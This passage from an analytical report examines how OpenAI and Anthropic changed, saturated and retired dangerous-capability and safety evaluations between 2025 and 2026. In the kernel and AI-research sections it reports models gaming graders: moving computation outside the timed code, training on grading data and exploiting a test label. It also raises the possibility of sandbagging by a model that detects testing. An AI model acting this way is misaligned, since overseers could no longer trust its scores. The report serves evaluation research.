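Differences in elicitation could also outweigh the difference between two Claude models. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks built by METR, Anthropic measured 0.21 for the later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.24 for its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR had already measured 0.51 for the older model. Anthropic said its scores were not directly comparable with METR's because the infrastructure differed. The 0.03 gain between models may still be sound, since Anthropic presumably tested both in the same way, but neither score is much evidence of what the models could do at their best.

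Anthropic (2025) corrected its Opus 4 card in September 2025 because the figures for one test, on impossible coding tasks, were wrong. The correct figures had appeared a month earlier in the next model's card, where readers of the original had little reason to look.

### Epoch AI's review of biology tests

In June 2025 the research group Epoch AI published *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), a review of how eight developers tested for biological risk. It sorted the tests in the most recent model cards by type. Automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biology tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Meta mentioned testing but gave almost no details. Ho and Berg found no information on whether xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had run any biology tests on their models.

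They concentrated on public benchmarks because those were the only results that anyone could easily compare over time and between companies. On the ten or so benchmarks they plotted, models mostly scored below human experts in early 2023. By mid-2025 models were clearly above the experts and close to full marks on most of the tests. Two of the three benchmarks that developers used most were largely saturated: the biology and chemistry parts of WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge, and the parts of LAB-Bench that developers used, which cover general laboratory research.

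The third test, SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, was not saturated. (OpenAI's virology troubleshooting questions also come from SecureBio.) The best model, o3, scored 43.8% on the version in which a model has to pick every correct option. Anthropic had called the test saturated because Claude had passed the expert baseline, an average of only 22.1%. Ho and Berg considered that a mistake. A test can keep measuring progress from one model to the next after models have beaten the experts, as long as there is room for scores to rise.

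Ho and Berg were much less sure what the rise meant for actual risk. A low score is good evidence that a model adds little danger, but a high score is ambiguous because question sets leave out much of the real work. In ProtocolQA, models have to find errors that the test's designers planted in published protocols, but an attacker could look up the correct protocol. WMDP's questions often resemble a science quiz. None of the tests covered the physical skills and laboratory access that sceptics regard as the main obstacles. Ho and Berg thought the sceptics had a point but might be overstating it, and they judged Anthropic largely justified in activating stronger safeguards for Opus 4 as a precaution.

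The remaining tests were hard to interpret. In Anthropic's trial of whether Claude helped people plan to acquire a bioweapon, participants with only the internet scored 25%, and the threshold for significant additional risk was a fivefold improvement. Taken literally, that means a score of 125%, and the card did not give the range of possible scores. Ho and Berg also found that people rarely knew how one company's model would do on another's private tests. As the public benchmarks saturated, researchers were therefore losing the ability to compare companies as well as to follow the trend over time.

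### Tests meant to certify

During the o1 episode, Roon also offered a general defence, writing that the preparedness tests were "more intended to certify that models are not dangerous" than to measure capability strictly. This was a social media post, not company policy, but it reasonably describes the purpose of a threshold test. If the only question is whether a model falls below a line, one sound measurement is enough, and it need not resemble the last one. It would even be wrong to keep an old harness for continuity when a better one brings out more of the model's ability.

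So the defence excuses new harnesses and harder tests, but not testing a weaker checkpoint, because a certificate has to apply to the model that people will use. It also requires tests that are clearly easier than the harmful task, because otherwise failing them does not show that a model is safe. *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear* examines whether the tests for o1-preview met this standard, and concludes that at least one of the biology tests was no real evidence that the model could not help a novice. Ho and Berg found that neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind specified clear risk thresholds for individual tests, so readers could not check the certificate against a pass mark either.

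OpenAI, too, used the tests to anticipate risks as well as to certify models. The five-stage scheme behind its long-form biology questions comes from its "early warning system" project. For o1, it wrote that models could not replace the hands-on laboratory skills a novice would need, and for o3-mini, that they could not "yet" replace them. In the o3 card, it wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and that it expected "current trends of rapidly increasing capability to continue". OpenAI published this trend-based forecast in the same card in which it cut the biology tests from ten to four.

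## August 2025 to November 2026: OpenAI and Google replace and revise their test sets

By August 2025, OpenAI's standard refusal test no longer distinguished between its models, because recent ones handled almost all of the test's requests safely. The test checks whether a model complies with requests for material that OpenAI forbids, such as hateful content or advice on illegal activities. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) called the test "relatively saturated" and said the company would soon stop publishing the results.

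OpenAI replaced the old set with the Production Benchmarks, a harder set it had first used for ChatGPT agent. Its conversations resemble real ChatGPT traffic and run over several turns, and a language model grades the outputs. OpenAI reported results on both sets for GPT-5 and for older models such as o3. Running the same models on both tests is the right way to link them, but this link is weak because the older models already scored close to the ceiling of the old test. The tests also measure somewhat different things, since a model may reliably refuse one blunt request and still comply in the fifth turn of a conversation. In practice, the old series of refusal scores ended here, and the new one could go back only as far as the older models OpenAI had included.

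### Tests built from older models' failures

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) explains that the company built the Production Benchmarks around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well. OpenAI notes that scores on such a set are lower than they would be on ordinary traffic. Choosing cases this way also biases any comparison with the models whose failures supplied them.

Suppose that models X and Y each handle 800 out of 1,000 conversations safely, and that Y also fails 100 of the 200 conversations that X fails. The two models are equally safe, but if a developer builds a test from X's 200 failures, X scores 0% and Y scores 50%. A test built from Y's failures would reverse those scores.

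Part of this bias comes from chance. A model's answers vary from run to run, so X's failures include some conversations that it usually handles well, and re-running X will raise its score above zero. Re-running does not remove the rest of the bias, because the test still contains all of X's lasting weak spots and none of the weak spots that only Y has.

This problem affects comparisons between two later models much less, provided that the developer does not change the set. If the developer keeps adding the latest model's failures, every new model will look better than its predecessor. When OpenAI describes the set in its two GPT-5.6 cards, it does not name the models whose failures it used or say when it last added any.

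OpenAI acknowledged the same effect in a jailbreak test for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI used attacker models to write prompts that would defeat earlier GPT models, then ran the prompts on Astra and two of those models. The earlier models refused less often, which OpenAI said was to be expected. Half of the prompts came from an attacker not used in Astra's training. This guards against Astra having learned one attacker's style, but the prompts still target its predecessors' weaknesses. A second test, in which the attacker adapts to each model's replies, is fairer to the older models, and Astra outperformed them on it too.

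### One name, changing contents

OpenAI kept the name Production Benchmarks for more than a year but changed much else about the tests. The comparison model changed with almost every release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) used GPT-5.2 Thinking as the main baseline. In July, OpenAI compared the GPT-5.6 family (Sol, Terra and the smaller Luna) with its previous thinking models and found similar results except on gore. In August, it updated Sol and Luna for ChatGPT and compared them with a June version of GPT-5.5 Instant, all at their lowest reasoning settings.

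In July OpenAI also merged "hate" and "harassment" into one category and renamed "violence" as "gore". It disclosed both changes. The gore results continue the violence series, but the merged category starts a new series that replaces the two earlier ones. In September OpenAI replaced its main metric, the share of outputs that were not unsafe, with a "safe completion rate" that also covers the model's actions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) still had a separate section for the challenging prompts in October.

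OpenAI also began to estimate refusals from a random sample of conversations instead of selected failures. It takes past ChatGPT conversations from users who allow this, has the new model rewrite the last reply, and counts how many of the new replies break its rules. This estimates the real rate of violations, so it can't saturate the way a fixed test does. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI forecast that violations involving sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies compared with GPT-5.5, and that bad replies on mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. These were the only statistically significant changes, and one of them could easily be chance, because OpenAI used a lenient cut-off and didn't correct for testing many categories.

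This method might have produced a better series than the Production Benchmarks, but it was interrupted too. OpenAI had published experimental forecasts for GPT-5.5, but by July it had changed its methods too much to compare those forecasts fairly with the model's later behavior.

### OpenAI's warning about comparing cards

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for the August update, warns that scores that appear in earlier system cards but not in the new table "should generally not be considered directly comparable" with the new results, because policies, graders, datasets and other details of the measurement change over time. OpenAI had used almost the same sentence in the July card and repeated it in September.

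The remedy is to rerun older models under the current conditions and print their scores beside the new ones. The best example in the August card is a test that compares four generations of models on how safely they respond to prompts about biology.

| Model | Severe-risk requests | Dual-use requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.900 | 0.921 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.961 | 0.955 |
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 0.958 | 0.926 |
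| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 0.943 | 0.911 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | 0.954 | 0.945 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (August) | 0.937 | 0.928 |

The August version of Sol does better than GPT-5.5 Thinking on dual-use requests, which could serve either legitimate research or misuse. The longer table shows that neither has matched GPT-5.4 Thinking, whereas a card with only the first two models would have suggested steady improvement.

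Most comparisons are shorter. For the Production Benchmarks, the August card compares the new models with only one predecessor. A reader can add the changes reported in two successive cards only if the middle model is the same in both and a point means the same on both versions of the test. The error also grows with each step. If each change has a standard error of 2 points and the errors are independent, the sum of four changes has a standard error of 4 points. The July and August 2026 comparisons don't connect properly, because the first is with thinking models and the second is with an Instant model.

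The other limit is that the older models' scores come from their latest versions, which may differ from those OpenAI tested at launch. In the table above, the July and August versions of GPT-5.6 Sol differ by 3.4 points on dual-use requests, more than twice the gap between GPT-5.5 Thinking and the July version. Both versions were in use at once, one in OpenAI's coding product Codex and the other in ChatGPT. In August OpenAI labeled them by month, but its September biology comparisons for Astra refer only to "GPT-5.6 Sol".

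Comparing a new model with the latest version of the old one makes sense for checking whether the new model is safer than the one people use now, but not for measuring progress between launches. If OpenAI has improved the old model's refusals since its launch, the comparison will understate that progress.

### Hacking tests that lasted two months

OpenAI's capture-the-flag test, on which o3 had made its large jump in April 2025, was mostly saturated by July 2026. OpenAI built a new set from 63 challenges that GPT-5.3-Codex had rarely solved, even with a lot of computing power. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 96.7% of them in the first card to use the set. The August version solved 97.06%, and in September OpenAI retired the set as saturated.

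Because OpenAI picked challenges that were hard for GPT-5.3-Codex, the set exaggerates the gap between that model and its successors. The ranking of the later models is more reliable. Sol scored highest, followed by Terra, GPT-5.5, Luna and GPT-5.4.

OpenAI retired two more cyber tests in September, CVE-Bench and VulnLMP. It considered CVE-Bench, which covers flaws in web applications, to be saturated too. It replaced VulnLMP, an open-ended search for flaws in widely used software, with automated tests and expert assessments. OpenAI judged that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its framework, so tests designed to detect the lower High level were of little further use.

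Three of the automated tests it used for Astra had already appeared in the July card as extra information, which should have provided an anchor. But OpenAI changed the scoring of at least two of them:

- ExploitBench asks models to turn 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, into working attacks. In July a model's score on each flaw was the share of 16 intermediate abilities it had demonstrated over five attempts. In September any attempt that achieved full control earned all 16. A model that took control after demonstrating 12 would therefore have gone from 75% to 100% without getting any better.

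- SEC-Bench Pro asks models to discover flaws in JavaScript engines. OpenAI kept the May 2026 version of the tasks, although a newer one existed, but replaced the public grader because it made mistakes that put a ceiling on scores. In the new procedure, a second AI agent checks what caused each crash.

OpenAI disclosed both changes and said that the first, together with updated infrastructure, raised scores slightly. Both seem to be improvements, but because of them readers can't use the July results and have to rely on whichever older models OpenAI scored again.

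Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench even at its lowest reasoning setting. Some of that score may come from memory of published flaws. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different published flaw and used that to take control. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended, and ran both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on it. Astra took full control much more often than Sol and used far fewer tokens. This result is better evidence of a real gain than the perfect score.

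Even a consistent table can cover too few tests to show a trend. In the August card, OpenAI reported how five models did on up to 13 simulated network attacks, counting an attack as passed if any of 16 attempts succeeded. Among them, GPT-5.3 Codex passed 76.9%, GPT-5.4 Thinking 69.2%, GPT-5.5 Thinking 92.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol 83.3%. Sol has no result for one scenario. On the other 12, it passed 10 and GPT-5.5 Thinking passed 11, so the apparent fall of 9 points reflects a difference of one scenario.

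Tests of resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, saturated at least as quickly. Scores on one such test rose from 0.649 for GPT-5.1 to 1.000 for GPT-5.5. OpenAI added two types of tougher automated attack to the GPT-5.6 card on 3 August. One month later, Astra resisted 99.99% of one type and 99.79% of the other.

### Biology tests at two levels

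OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High capability in biology as a precaution, without firm evidence that it could help a novice create a known threat. It gave GPT-5.6 and Astra the same rating. The question now is whether a model has reached the Critical level, meaning it could help an expert develop a dangerous new threat or do all the engineering without people. The table covers tests for both levels. Where Astra has two percentages, the first counts refusals as wrong and the second counts them as right.

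| Test | Level | July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol | August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol | September 2026, GPT-6 Astra | October 2026, GPT-Rosalind-6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | High | 55.5%, 350 questions | Above threshold (31%) | 55.8% / 63.1%, 322 questions | Kept as "multi-select" |
| ProtocolQA | High | 43.5% | 44.1% | 41.4% / 45.4% | Kept |
| Tacit knowledge | High | 84.1% (Terra, the best of the family) | 83.0% (Luna, the better of two) | 63.3% / 90.0% | Not listed |
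| TroubleshootingBench | High | 48.0% | Above threshold (36.4%) | 48.4% / 63.5% | Kept |
| Biorisk knowledge | Not stated | – | – | – | Listed |
| Packaging of AAV, a virus used in gene therapy | Critical | 0.529 | Not run | 0.528 | Kept |
| Protein binding | Critical | Below threshold (30%) | Below threshold | 0.0%, then retired | – |
| DNA design | Critical | Below threshold (90%) | Below threshold | 11.3%, then retired | – |
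| Function of SHP2, a human protein | Critical | – | – | 0.40 | Kept |
| Coronavirus cell entry | Critical | – | – | 0.42 | Kept |
| Evolution of bacterial viruses | Critical | – | – | 13.13 (lower is better) | Kept |

ProtocolQA comes closest to providing a long series of comparable scores. It has used 108 open-ended questions since January 2025, when o3-mini scored 23%, and Astra's score is still well below the maximum. The rise to over 40% probably reflects real progress, although the grader and the elicitation may have changed. OpenAI now describes the 54% human baseline from the o3-mini card as the score of an expert at the 80th percentile rather than as the experts' consensus.

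On the virology test, o1 scored 59% in 2024, when it had to pick one answer per question. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55.5% in 2026 on a multi-select version, which required it to identify every correct statement and no incorrect ones, so its lower score is not a decline. OpenAI also cut the test from 350 questions to 322 between August and September, and its description of the test does not explain why. Depending on which 28 questions it removed, Sol's 55.5% on the larger set could correspond to anything from about 52% to 60% on the smaller one. The 0.3-point difference between Sol and Astra is therefore meaningless, but a reader who has only the launch scores would not know that the test had changed.

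The treatment of refusals makes a bigger difference. Astra refused more biology questions than earlier models. On the 60-question tacit knowledge test, it scored 63% with refusals counted as wrong and 90% with them counted as right, which corresponds to 38 correct answers and 16 refusals. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risk, leaves out refused questions, which would give 86%. OpenAI prefers the highest figure because it is a cautious upper limit, but warned that the very large jumps in some of Astra's reported scores came mostly from safety training rather than greater ability.

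One chart in the July card has the same kind of mismatch. OpenAI plotted GPT-5.4's tacit knowledge score without the adjustment for refusals, at 65%, although the adjusted score was 83.8%. OpenAI explained this in the text, but a reader who looked only at the chart would see a large gain from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Terra, even though their adjusted scores differ by 0.3 points.

OpenAI suspects that both the tacit knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench have saturated, and is considering retiring them. Saturation is plausible for the tacit knowledge test, but it is a strange diagnosis for TroubleshootingBench, where GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 48%. OpenAI's evidence was that Sol scored slightly lower than GPT-5.5, a difference OpenAI thought might be noise. Akhtar and colleagues would call this stagnation. Unless mistakes in the questions or the grader prevent any model from scoring much higher, a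 better model could still do so, and retiring the test would remove the chance to see that improvement.

### Two sets of Critical-level tests

No Critical-level biology test has a result in both the August card and OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), which covers a life-sciences model released at the end of October. OpenAI ran the protein-binding and DNA tests in August but had dropped both by October. Only AAV packaging appears in both lists of tests, and OpenAI skipped it in August. Under OpenAI's rules, a majority of the three tests determined the outcome, and the other two had already come out below their thresholds.

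That was a reasonable way to save work if the only aim was to decide whether the model had reached the Critical level, but it removed the only link between the two cards for anyone following the trend. OpenAI also skipped its tests of AI self-improvement in August because it judged the updated model to be about as capable as July's.

In the Astra card, OpenAI reported the old tests one last time alongside the new ones and gave GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on most of them. This overlap is close to a bridge study and still lets readers connect the two sets. Astra scored lower than Sol on both of the old tests (0.0% against 7.6% on protein binding and 11.27% against 13.7% on DNA design). On the new ones, it scored higher on SHP2 (0.40 against 0.30) and about the same on coronavirus cell entry (0.42 against 0.43). The AAV score has hardly changed in three generations, from 0.528 for GPT-5.5 to 0.529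 for Sol and 0.528 for Astra. The scores moved so little, and sometimes in opposite directions, that nobody could work out a reliable conversion from the old tests to the new.

OpenAI had good reasons to retire the old tests, though saturation was not one of them. In the protein-binding test, a model sees five candidate proteins without being told that exactly one works. Some unfinished versions of the model worked this out from a label in the test's software that included the words "single_true". If picking the one true binder is enough to earn credit, a model that knows this and picks at random would be right 20% of the time, well above Sol's 7.6%. The DNA test used another AI model's predictions as the correct answers, so OpenAI could not tell whether a higher score reflected better biology or closer imitation of that model's mistakes.

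The new tests use unpublished laboratory results, which makes contamination much less likely. OpenAI set the provisional thresholds after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. It expects to change both the methods and the thresholds, so the series of comparable scores may break again soon.

### The small falls for GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, covers the successor to GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, described its biology results as a slight regression on the High-level tests and small net progress on the Critical-level ones. A more capable model would probably not have become worse at biology, so something else may have lowered the High-level scores.

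A small fall in score could be due to chance. The standard error is about 4 points for a score near 48% on TroubleshootingBench's 156 questions, and almost 3 points for a score near 56% on the 322 virology questions. Running each question several times makes a score steadier, but the score still depends on which questions were chosen.

Refusals are another possible cause. If OpenAI counts them as correct answers, a model that refuses less can score lower without knowing any less. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a drop in refusals on a different task. An early variant of the model rarely refused requests about evading DNA-synthesis screening, unlike earlier models under similar conditions. OpenAI then supplied a variant that always refused.

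The more worrying possibility is sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. Mowshowitz raised this mainly as a general concern, not in response to these scores. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of detecting when it was being tested. OpenAI said the predecessor could already underperform undetected when testers told it to, but this does not show that either model does so unprompted. SecureBio's own tests found "mixed changes" in biological ability and no distinct step up, which fits with a flat trend. This is only modest reassurance, because a model that underperformed deliberately in OpenAI's tests might also do so in SecureBio's. Chance and refusals are enough to explain a slight fall, but the scores alone cannot rule out sandbagging.

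OpenAI also tried several new biology tests on GPT-6.2, and *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes them. One uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics to test whether the model can predict if an experiment will support a hypothesis. Another grades new methods in computational biology for accuracy and novelty. In a third, from Sequitur Research, the model runs a simulated laboratory for what would be several weeks of work. OpenAI has no threshold yet for the laboratory test. It presents these tests as exploratory, and they will be most useful for tracking the trend if OpenAI runs them again, unchanged, on the next model.

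### Google's alert levels

Unlike OpenAI's framework, Google DeepMind's sets an alert threshold below each of its capability thresholds, which it calls critical capability levels, to give early warning. In 2025, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert threshold for help with cyber attacks without reaching the critical level, and later reported the same for Gemini 3 Pro.

Repeating an alert level makes reports easier to compare because the verdicts take the same form. But it shows little about the pace of change, since a model that has just triggered the alert gets the same verdict as one just short of the critical level. Readers need scores from the same tests under the same rules to tell the two apart.

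## November 2025 to May 2026: Anthropic's scored tests stop separating its models

Anthropic long relied on what it calls rule-out tests to judge dangerous capabilities. A model with the capability would have to pass such a test, so a model that fails is below the threshold. A pass only means that the test can no longer rule the capability out. By November 2025, when Anthropic published its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model had roughly reached the pass marks on its AI-research tests. Six months later, Anthropic had few scored tests left that a new model could fail, and it based its conclusions largely on the opinions of staff and outside experts.

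Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026, the one for Claude Mythos Preview in April and the one for Claude Opus 4.8 in May. Mythos Preview was so good at hacking that Anthropic gave it only to selected partners, for defensive work. Opus 4.8 is newer but weaker than Mythos Preview, so lower scores in the last column of the table are unsurprising. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8, so a test marked "added" in that column may have first appeared in the Opus 4.7 card. A dash means the card has no result.

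| Area | Test | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Cybench, public hacking challenges | 82% | 93% | 100% | Dropped |
| Cyber | Anthropic's own hacking challenges | Reported | Reported | Dropped | – |
| Cyber | CyberGym, known flaws in real software | Reported | 66% | 83% | Kept |
| Cyber | Exploits for Firefox 147 | – | – | Added | Kept |
| Cyber | ExploitBench and OSS-Fuzz | – | – | – | Added |
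| Biology | Virology Capabilities Test | 47.7% | 48.3% | 57.4% | 47.0% |
| Biology | Two long virology tasks | 0.85, 0.91 | 0.79, 0.90 | 0.81, 0.94 | 0.77, 0.89 |
| Biology | Evading the screening of DNA orders | Failed | Failed | 0 of 10 pathogens | 7 of 10 pathogens |
| Biology | Creative biology questions | 52% | 60% | Dropped | – |
| Biology | Short computational biology tasks | 3 of 6 passed | 6 of 6 passed | Dropped | – |
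| Biology | RNA sequence design | – | – | Added | Kept |
| Biology | Packaging of AAV capsids | – | – | – | Added |
| Biology | Expert red-teaming and trials with volunteers | Run | Run | Run | Not run |
| AI research | Tasks with open-ended scores | Reported | Reported | For comparison only | Dropped |
| AI research | Most tasks with a maximum score | Reported | Reported | Dropped | – |
| AI research | Staff survey | 18 people | 16 people | 18 people | Not run |

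### Three versions of Cybench

In February Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 had saturated all its cyber tests, and that the company "can no longer use current benchmarks to track capability progression". The main evidence was Cybench, a public set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges. Opus 4.6 solved an average of 93% of them in a single attempt, and all of them given 30 attempts.

The scores leading up to this are not fully comparable. Anthropic ran 39 of the 40 challenges on Opus 4.5, 37 on Opus 4.6 and 35 on Mythos Preview, citing problems with its infrastructure and sometimes a lack of time. It reported a score of 82% for Opus 4.5 in that model's own card but 79% in the next card, where it did not explain the change. Leaving out two challenges could not have caused the drop, because even if Opus 4.5 had solved both of them every time, its average on the other 37 would still have been about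 81%.

Two months later Anthropic disclosed that its grader had marked some successful solutions as wrong, so the scores in the Mythos Preview card may not be comparable with earlier ones. Grading errors may account for some of the 7 points that Opus 4.6 had seemed to miss. Mythos Preview solved all 35 Cybench challenges in each of ten attempts. Anthropic decided that Cybench was no longer informative enough about its best models, and the card for Opus 4.8 does not list it.

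In CyberGym, a model gets one attempt to reproduce each of 1,507 known flaws in open-source software from a short description. Anthropic counted it among the saturated tests in February, when Opus 4.6 had solved only 66%. In the next system card, Mythos Preview solved 83%, a gain about ten times its standard error, so Anthropic's statement was too sweeping.

The April card also introduced a test in which the model has to turn crashes in Firefox 147 into working attacks. The model gets five attempts at each of 50 groups of crashes, but Anthropic found that almost every successful run used the same two bugs, whichever crash the model had started from. When Anthropic ran the test again without those bugs, Mythos Preview still came out ahead, using four distinct bugs in all, while Opus 4.6 could use only one, and that unreliably. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model, did better without the two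 bugs than with them. Anthropic suspects that it had been wasting attempts on flaws it could recognise as promising but could not exploit. A longer series built on this test would mostly measure how models handle a few flaws in one browser.

Anthropic's own hacking challenges also disappeared in April. Results for the smallest group, on attacking networks, had always been hard to follow. The November and February cards both describe four of these challenges, but one card's chart counts solutions out of six and the other's shows five solved out of five.

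### Biology scores that fall as well as rise

The best biology series in these cards comes from the Virology Capabilities Test, which Ho and Berg thought Anthropic had been wrong to call saturated. Anthropic kept the test, still required models to pick every correct option, and wrote in the last two cards that the test was unmodified. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 42.9%, the next two scores were 47.7% and 48.3%, and Mythos Preview scored 57.4%. Opus 4.7 then scored 50% and Opus 4.8 scored 47.0%. If Anthropic's version has about as many questions as OpenAI's, the standard error is almost 3 points, so only the rise to Mythos Preview and the drop after it are clear.

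For its automated biology tests, Anthropic reported the highest score from any of several saved versions of a model, including versions trained not to refuse. This is sensible caution when deciding whether a model might be dangerous, but it adds some noise to a trend. Testing more versions tends to produce a higher maximum, and it is unclear from the cards whether Anthropic tested the same number of versions for each model.

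Scores on the two long virology tasks, in which a model plans how to obtain a dangerous virus, are close to their ceiling. On the first task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.89, and the four later models in the table scored 0.845, 0.79, 0.81 and 0.77. In the Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic mistakenly described 0.845 as higher than 0.89. The lower scores are not good evidence that Claude models got worse at virology, since results on the other biology tests suggest the opposite. The pass mark of 0.80 falls within this noise, so Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 narrowly failed while Mythos Preview narrowly passed.

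In the DNA test, a model must design fragments that could be assembled into a pathogen and would evade screening by companies that make DNA to order. In April, Mythos Preview did worse than Opus 4.6 and succeeded on none of the ten pathogens. In May, Opus 4.8 succeeded on seven. Anthropic attributed most of the gap to its grading script, which had wrongly penalised a reasonable approach Mythos Preview had chosen. The company did not rely on this test for its decisions, but anyone plotting the scores would have seen a sudden leap from Mythos Preview to Opus 4.8, a weaker model.

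Anthropic dropped the biology tests that Opus 4.5 had already saturated, but it dropped others for different reasons. It left out SecureBio's creative biology questions, on which the score had just risen from 52% to 60%, because expert red-teaming had superseded them. It dropped the short computational biology tasks because of new doubts about how it had specified and scored them. Those doubts also make the rise from three passes to six weaker evidence of progress.

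Anthropic took more care to allow comparisons when it introduced its new biology tests. Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company, provided a task in which the model studies a small set of unpublished measurements, predicts how well other RNA sequences will work and then designs better ones. Dyno had given the same task to 57 specialists since 2018. Anthropic ran Mythos Preview and several older Claude models on it eight times each. Mythos Preview's average score was in the top quarter of the human results for both prediction and design, but below the best human score for each.

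Opus 4.8 then beat Mythos Preview on one of the original measures, the correlation between predicted and actual results across all the sequences (0.786 against 0.768). Anthropic added a second measure that covers only the top 5% of sequences, where Opus 4.8 scored −0.03 and Mythos Preview 0.21. It had a good reason, since a laboratory would make only the most promising designs. But the new measure, added after the fact, reversed an inconvenient result, and Anthropic then used it to argue that Opus 4.8 was no more dangerous. The card reports both measures for both models, so readers can judge for themselves.

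### The kernel task

Some of the scores in Anthropic's AI-research tests have no upper limit. For instance, a model may have to make a program run faster, and its score is the speed-up. Anthropic also estimated how long a skilled person would need to reach various scores.

| Task | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Human equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel (speed-up) | 252× | 190× | 399× | 200× = 8 hours, 300× = 40 hours |
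| Training a small language model (speed-up) | 16.5× | 34× | 51.9× | 4× = 4–8 hours |
| Controlling a four-legged robot (score) | 19.5 | 21.0 | 30.9 | 12 = 4 hours |
| Time-series forecasting (error, lower is better) | 5.71 | 5.80 | 4.55 | 5.3 = 40 hours |
| Compiler for a new language (hard tests passed) | 69.4% | 65.8% | 77.2% | 90% = 40 hours |
| Second internal suite (average score) | 0.604 | 0.612 | 0.65 | No estimate; rule-out line at 0.6 |

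Opus 4.6 did better than Opus 4.5 on three of these and worse on the other three. Mythos Preview beat both on all six. Recent models had passed nearly all the rule-out lines, so Anthropic did not use the results in its decision and published them only so that readers could compare models. They are still some of the clearest evidence in the card that Mythos Preview was better at this kind of work.

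Anthropic removed the tasks scored between 0 and 1 because it said they no longer separated recent models. It kept the compiler task, though, even though that score is also capped, at 100% of tests passed. One of the removed tasks had models write software to help a weaker model play a text-based game. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 had the same best score on it, 0.975, but Opus 4.5's average was below the 0.9 pass mark and Opus 4.6's was well above it. The task looked saturated partly because Anthropic used the best of many runs as the score. The Mythos Preview card also has no result for a hard subset of SWE-bench Verified among the AI-research tests. Opus 4.5 had solved 21 of the subset's 45 problems and Opus 4.6 an average of 21.24, so scores had stagnated below half marks rather than saturated.

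A kernel is a small program that performs one of an AI model's core calculations on a chip, and faster kernels make training cheaper. On this task, using Anthropic's standard harness, Opus 4.6 scored 0.75 times as high as Opus 4.5, and Mythos Preview scored 2.1 times as high as Opus 4.6. When Anthropic tried Opus 4.6 with an experimental harness, its score rose from 190× to 427×, a factor of almost 2.25.

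**Changing the harness therefore moved the score more than either change of model did.** Opus 4.6 with the experimental harness scored higher than Mythos Preview with the standard one. By Anthropic's human equivalents, Opus 4.6 did a little less than a day's work with the standard harness and more than a week's with the experimental one. Anthropic was right to keep the standard harness for the comparison with Mythos Preview and to state the 427× separately.

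Mythos Preview's score with the experimental harness is missing. If the harness multiplied every model's score by the same factor, that score would be about 900×. The true figure could be much lower, because the chip limits how fast a kernel can run and a stronger model might need the harness less. Only a run of Mythos Preview with that harness could show how much the best system Anthropic could build had improved between February and April.

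All these kernel scores are the best of many runs, so they vary more than averages would, because one lucky idea in thirty attempts can set the score. The fall from 252× to 190× may be due to chance alone.

Open-ended scores also reward a model for finding loopholes. Earlier cards had included two stricter versions of the kernel task that banned certain shortcuts. Anthropic dropped them because its harness kept prompting the model to improve further, which often led it to break the rules, and the grader accepted the results. Mythos Preview found two new tricks. In the language-model task, it moved the computation outside the timed part of the program. In the forecasting task, it found the grading data and trained on them. Anthropic excluded these runs and had people check every top score. A reader has to trust that the same checks would have caught similar tricks by earlier models.

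### The context-length bug

While testing Mythos Preview, Anthropic found a bug in its software that had limited models to a context of 200,000 tokens, even if they could use a million. The context is the amount of text a model can take into account at once, so on a long task, a model with a smaller context may no longer have access to what it has already tried. Anthropic retested Opus 4.6 to find out whether the bug had hurt its performance.

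The re-run made almost no difference. In the new comparison table, only the forecasting error differs from the February card, improving from 5.86 to 5.80. Repeated runs of such tasks seldom give exactly the same best result, so Anthropic presumably kept the old score unless the new run beat it. The re-run was still worth doing, because a repair made only for the new model could have looked like progress. Anthropic acknowledged more generally that it had discovered some oversights late in its testing that could have led it to underestimate the model.

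By May, Anthropic no longer reported results on any of these tasks for its new model, Opus 4.8. It placed the model between Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview using its own version of an index that combines many benchmarks. It had also begun using this index to calculate whether progress was speeding up.

### New thresholds under the same verdict

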